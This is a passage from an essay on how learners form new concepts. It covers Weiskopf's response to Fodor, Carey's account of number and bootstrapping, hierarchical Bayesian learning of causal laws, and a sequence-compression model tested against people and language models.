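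Weiskopf rejects the first step. Learning need not involve confirming a hypothesis, because people also learn by acquiring lasting new abilities in response to evidence, as when they learn to recognize a complicated shape. He proposes that a learner can form a concept in two stages. A child playing with a toy might first judge that some kind of thing makes it light up, then create a new mental symbol for that kind, whatever it turns out to be. Drescher's program did something similar when it created an item for the unseen condition that made a rule work.

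In Weiskopf's example, a child sees her father use the same kind of object on his face every morning and creates a symbol for razors. The description "the kind of object my father uses on his face every morning" only fixes what the symbol stands for, and she can later discard the description. If her father grew a beard, the description would no longer pick out razors, but her symbol still would.

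A symbol for "whatever kind of thing causes these effects" has an advantage over a macro-variable because it can still refer to the same kind after the learner's beliefs about that kind change. A macro-variable is defined by an abstraction map, which specifies which states get which value, so changing the map changes the variable. But people can change almost everything they believe about gold and still be thinking about gold. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, points out that we treat membership of a natural kind as something for science to discover, so neither a definition nor our current beliefs can settle it. A learner could attach the symbol to a macro-variable and treat the current map as its best guess about the kind.

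A defender of Fodor could reply that the symbol lets the child express nothing new, because she could already pick out razors by what her father does with them. Weiskopf answers that being a razor and being the thing her father uses are different properties, even if the same objects have both. With a symbol for razors as such, the child can have thoughts that the description didn't allow.

This answer is less convincing for macro-variables. A learner that can distinguish four states could in principle group them in 15 ways, and coarsening only selects one of these. In that sense, Fodor's conclusion stands. But the proposal only requires learners to start using variables they hadn't used before, even if they could already express them, and finding a useful one among thousands of possible groupings is an achievement.

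Weiskopf's account also requires some initial concepts. A learner can't think "the kind of thing that causes these effects" without some grasp of kinds and causes.

### Cause, seven and prime number

Carey, a developmental psychologist, argues that no combination of perceptual features such as shapes, colours and paths of motion can express "cause" or "seven". She concludes that infants must start with more than perception. In her account, they have evolved systems for representing objects, agents and number, which she calls "core cognition". Infants also have some innate understanding of causes. By six months, they interpret certain collisions as one object making another move.

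This is compatible with the proposal, which starts from causal regularities and so assumes that the learner can represent causes. But it means the proposal can't explain where the concept of cause comes from. In a commentary published with Carey's article, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill suggests that an infant's notion of cause may differ from an adult's, in which case children would have to construct the adult notion later.

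Number is a harder case. According to Carey, infants can keep track of three or four individual objects and roughly estimate the size of larger sets, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. She proposes that children learn to represent such numbers by "Quinian bootstrapping", in which a learner first acquires a set of symbols that have little meaning except their relations to one another, then gradually fills in the meaning.

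Middle-class American children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" shortly after their second birthday, but at first the words are only a list in a fixed order. They learn that "one" applies to single things and, seven to nine months later, that "two" applies to pairs. They then learn what "three" and "four" mean. After that, they notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object to a set, and infer that this holds for every number word they know. They come to understand how counting works a year and a half to two years after they learn to recite the list.

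Coarsening can reproduce part of a concept such as prime number. Suppose a child tries to arrange square tiles in a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. This works with 12 tiles but not with 7. Grouping the numbers from 1 to 12 by whether it works puts 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 in one group and 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 in the other. The second group contains all the primes up to 12, but also 1. Mathematicians don't count 1 as prime because if they did, numbers would no longer have a unique factorization into primes. The child couldn't discover that reason, or prove that there are infinitely many primes, by moving tiles.

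The child can change the number of tiles from 7 to 8, but no intervention can stop 7 being prime. Experience with causes may help a learner notice a mathematical pattern, but the concept "prime number" doesn't refer to a cause, and its content depends on definitions and proofs. The proposal therefore can't be a complete theory of concepts, even if it is right about temperature.

Carey also describes learners who have to split a concept. Many children don't distinguish weight from density and insist that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. The Florentine Experimenters, a group of early scientists, used a single notion for heat and temperature. A learner that only merged states could never separate such notions. It would also have to notice that its coarse variable gave inconsistent predictions, then return to the details and divide them differently, as researchers did when they replaced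 total cholesterol with LDL and HDL. One school curriculum that Carey discusses prompts this kind of revision by having children who say that a grain of rice weighs 0 grams find that 50 grains have a measurable weight.

Carey thinks that bootstrapping requires external symbols, such as words or mathematical notation. In another commentary, Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard ask why a learner couldn't use empty internal symbols instead. They argue that evolution must have created the first representations without language. If they are right, a learner without language could go through something like bootstrapping, perhaps starting with symbols like those Weiskopf describes.

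### Learning the general law first

A learner can also start with a general law and work out the details from it. *Learning Causal Laws* (Tenenbaum and Niyogi, 2003) argues that a causal graph of one system leaves out important knowledge, namely the laws that help people think of sensible graphs for new systems. For example, a doctor who sees an unfamiliar illness already assumes that diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse.

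A hierarchical Bayesian learner estimates the probabilities of general laws and of particular causal models at the same time, so it can learn a law before it learns the causal models of the many systems that the law covers.

For example, suppose each of 40 toy machines has four buttons and a light. The learner considers two laws equally likely at the start. Under one, exactly one button on each machine works the light. Under the other, each button has an independent 50% chance of working. The learner presses one button on each machine, and 10 lights come on. The first law predicts a light a quarter of the time and the second predicts one half the time, so the evidence favours the first law by a factor of

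(1/4)¹⁰ × (3/4)³⁰ ÷ (1/2)⁴⁰ ≈ 187

The learner is now over 99% sure that each machine has exactly one working button, but for each of the 30 machines that stayed dark, it does not know which of the other three buttons works. It knows the law better than the individual machines because all 40 machines provide evidence about the law, while only one press provides evidence about each machine. The law also makes further learning faster, since the learner can stop testing a machine as soon as one button works.

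Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum, in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, call this effect the "blessing of abstraction". They wrote a general theory of causality and a range of alternatives in a logical language. Their program then used data on which events occurred together in several systems to learn a general theory and a model of each system at the same time. It often found the correct general theory before the correct models.

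The journal version of *Learning a Theory of Causality* adds simple "perceptual input analyzers", which made the general theory easier to learn. The paper suggests that the most efficient design for a learner may be to build in these analyzers and a powerful way of learning, but no abstract notion of cause. This is a possible alternative to Carey's view that infants have innate representations of causes, though the results come from simulations and don't show that infants learn this way. The program also started with a language in which it could state the correct theory, so a follower of Fodor could say that it chose a theory instead of acquiring a new one.

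When a learner builds upward from a single system, mistakes at one level can carry over to the next. A hierarchical Bayesian learner can use evidence from many systems to correct its model of one of them. It also learns what different systems have in common, which would help it apply "temperature" to both a room and a child. But Goodman and colleagues' program is given its events ready-made, so it doesn't explain how a learner divides a stream of experience into events. Coarsening addresses that problem, and a learner could use both methods.

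### Examples, words and compression

According to prototype and exemplar theories, which don't start from causes, people classify something by comparing it with a category's typical features or remembered examples. This explains why some members of a category seem more typical than others. Carey notes that people list features of birds such as flying, singing and nesting in trees, and that birds with more of these features seem more typical. A macro-variable with the values "bird" and "not a bird" doesn't capture these differences in typicality.

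Similarity theories have trouble explaining where the features come from. As Carey points out, features such as "lays eggs" are no less abstract than "bird". Similarity theories also don't explain why things that look alike can belong to different categories, or why things that look very different can belong to the same one. Causal grouping explains both, because it compares things by their effects.

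Words can draw attention to categories that a learner wouldn't otherwise notice. Weiskopf describes a 2002 study by Fei Xu in which nine-month-old babies saw a toy duck and a ball emerge from behind a screen, one at a time. If the babies heard a different word for each toy, they distinguished the toys and so expected two objects behind the screen. They didn't if they heard the same word for both toys, no word, or tones instead of words. In other studies, preschool children were better at grouping varied pictures into broad categories such as "animal" when they heard a new noun. Weiskopf suggests that the child assumes things with the same name share an important property, creates a symbol for that property, and then tries to find out what that property is.

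Language and teaching explain better than coarsening how people acquire concepts such as "germ" and "planet", which few could discover alone, and why people in a community tend to use the same concepts. Different groupings suit different goals, so a learner can infer from a shared word which grouping other people find useful. But somebody had to form the concept before anyone could teach it, and they could have done so by coarsening.

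Learners can also form categories by compressing experience without considering causes. Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024), in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, developed the hierarchical variable learning model, which does this for sequences. It uses two operations:

- **Chunking:** if two items follow each other more often than chance would predict, the model joins them into a single unit.
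- **Forming variables:** if different units appear between the same neighbours, the model puts them in one category.

Suppose a record of somebody's kitchen habits contains "open cupboard, take cup, pour" and "open cupboard, take glass, pour". The model could put "take cup" and "take glass" in one category, then build a longer unit, "open cupboard, take X, pour". It can then group and combine the results of earlier rounds, so the categories become more abstract. With each round, the model describes sequences more briefly and generalizes better to new ones, but it predicts less precisely which item will fill each place.

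Wu and colleagues compared the model with 112 people who had to memorize sequences of 12 colours. The control group practised the same sequence 40 times:

BADF DCBF FEDB

The other group practised a pattern with three changing places, where each X could be colour A, C or E:

BXDF DXBF FXDB

Both groups then had to recall sequences with a new pattern:

DXBF FXDB BXFD

The group that had practised with changing colours recalled the new sequences faster, which suggests that they had learned which places could vary and which colours could fill them. However, the first eight places of the new pattern are the same as the last eight of the practice pattern. The test therefore shows that people can handle changing items in a partly familiar sequence, but not that they can transfer a category to an unrelated sequence.

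The less likely a sequence was under the model, the longer people took to recall it, with a correlation of 0.86 during practice and 0.70 in the new task. But a simpler model that formed chunks and no variables also assigned higher probabilities to the new sequences after practice with changing colours, so the difference between the groups isn't strong evidence that people form variables.

Wu and colleagues also prompted GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with the practice sequences. The type of practice didn't affect how well the models predicted the new sequences. These models are far weaker than today's, so the result doesn't show a lasting difference between people and language models.

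Compression of this kind suits grammar, music and other sequences in which an item's role depends on what comes before and after it. Even there, Wu and colleagues' model can't form a category for items at the start or end of a sequence. It also can't distinguish causes from other events that occur at the same point in a sequence. In a weather record, a falling barometer needle and gathering clouds might both come between a drop in air pressure and rain, so the model could put them in the same category, even though only the clouds produce rain. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes a proof by Richens and Everitt that any agent able to generalize well across a suitable range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model, at least implicitly.
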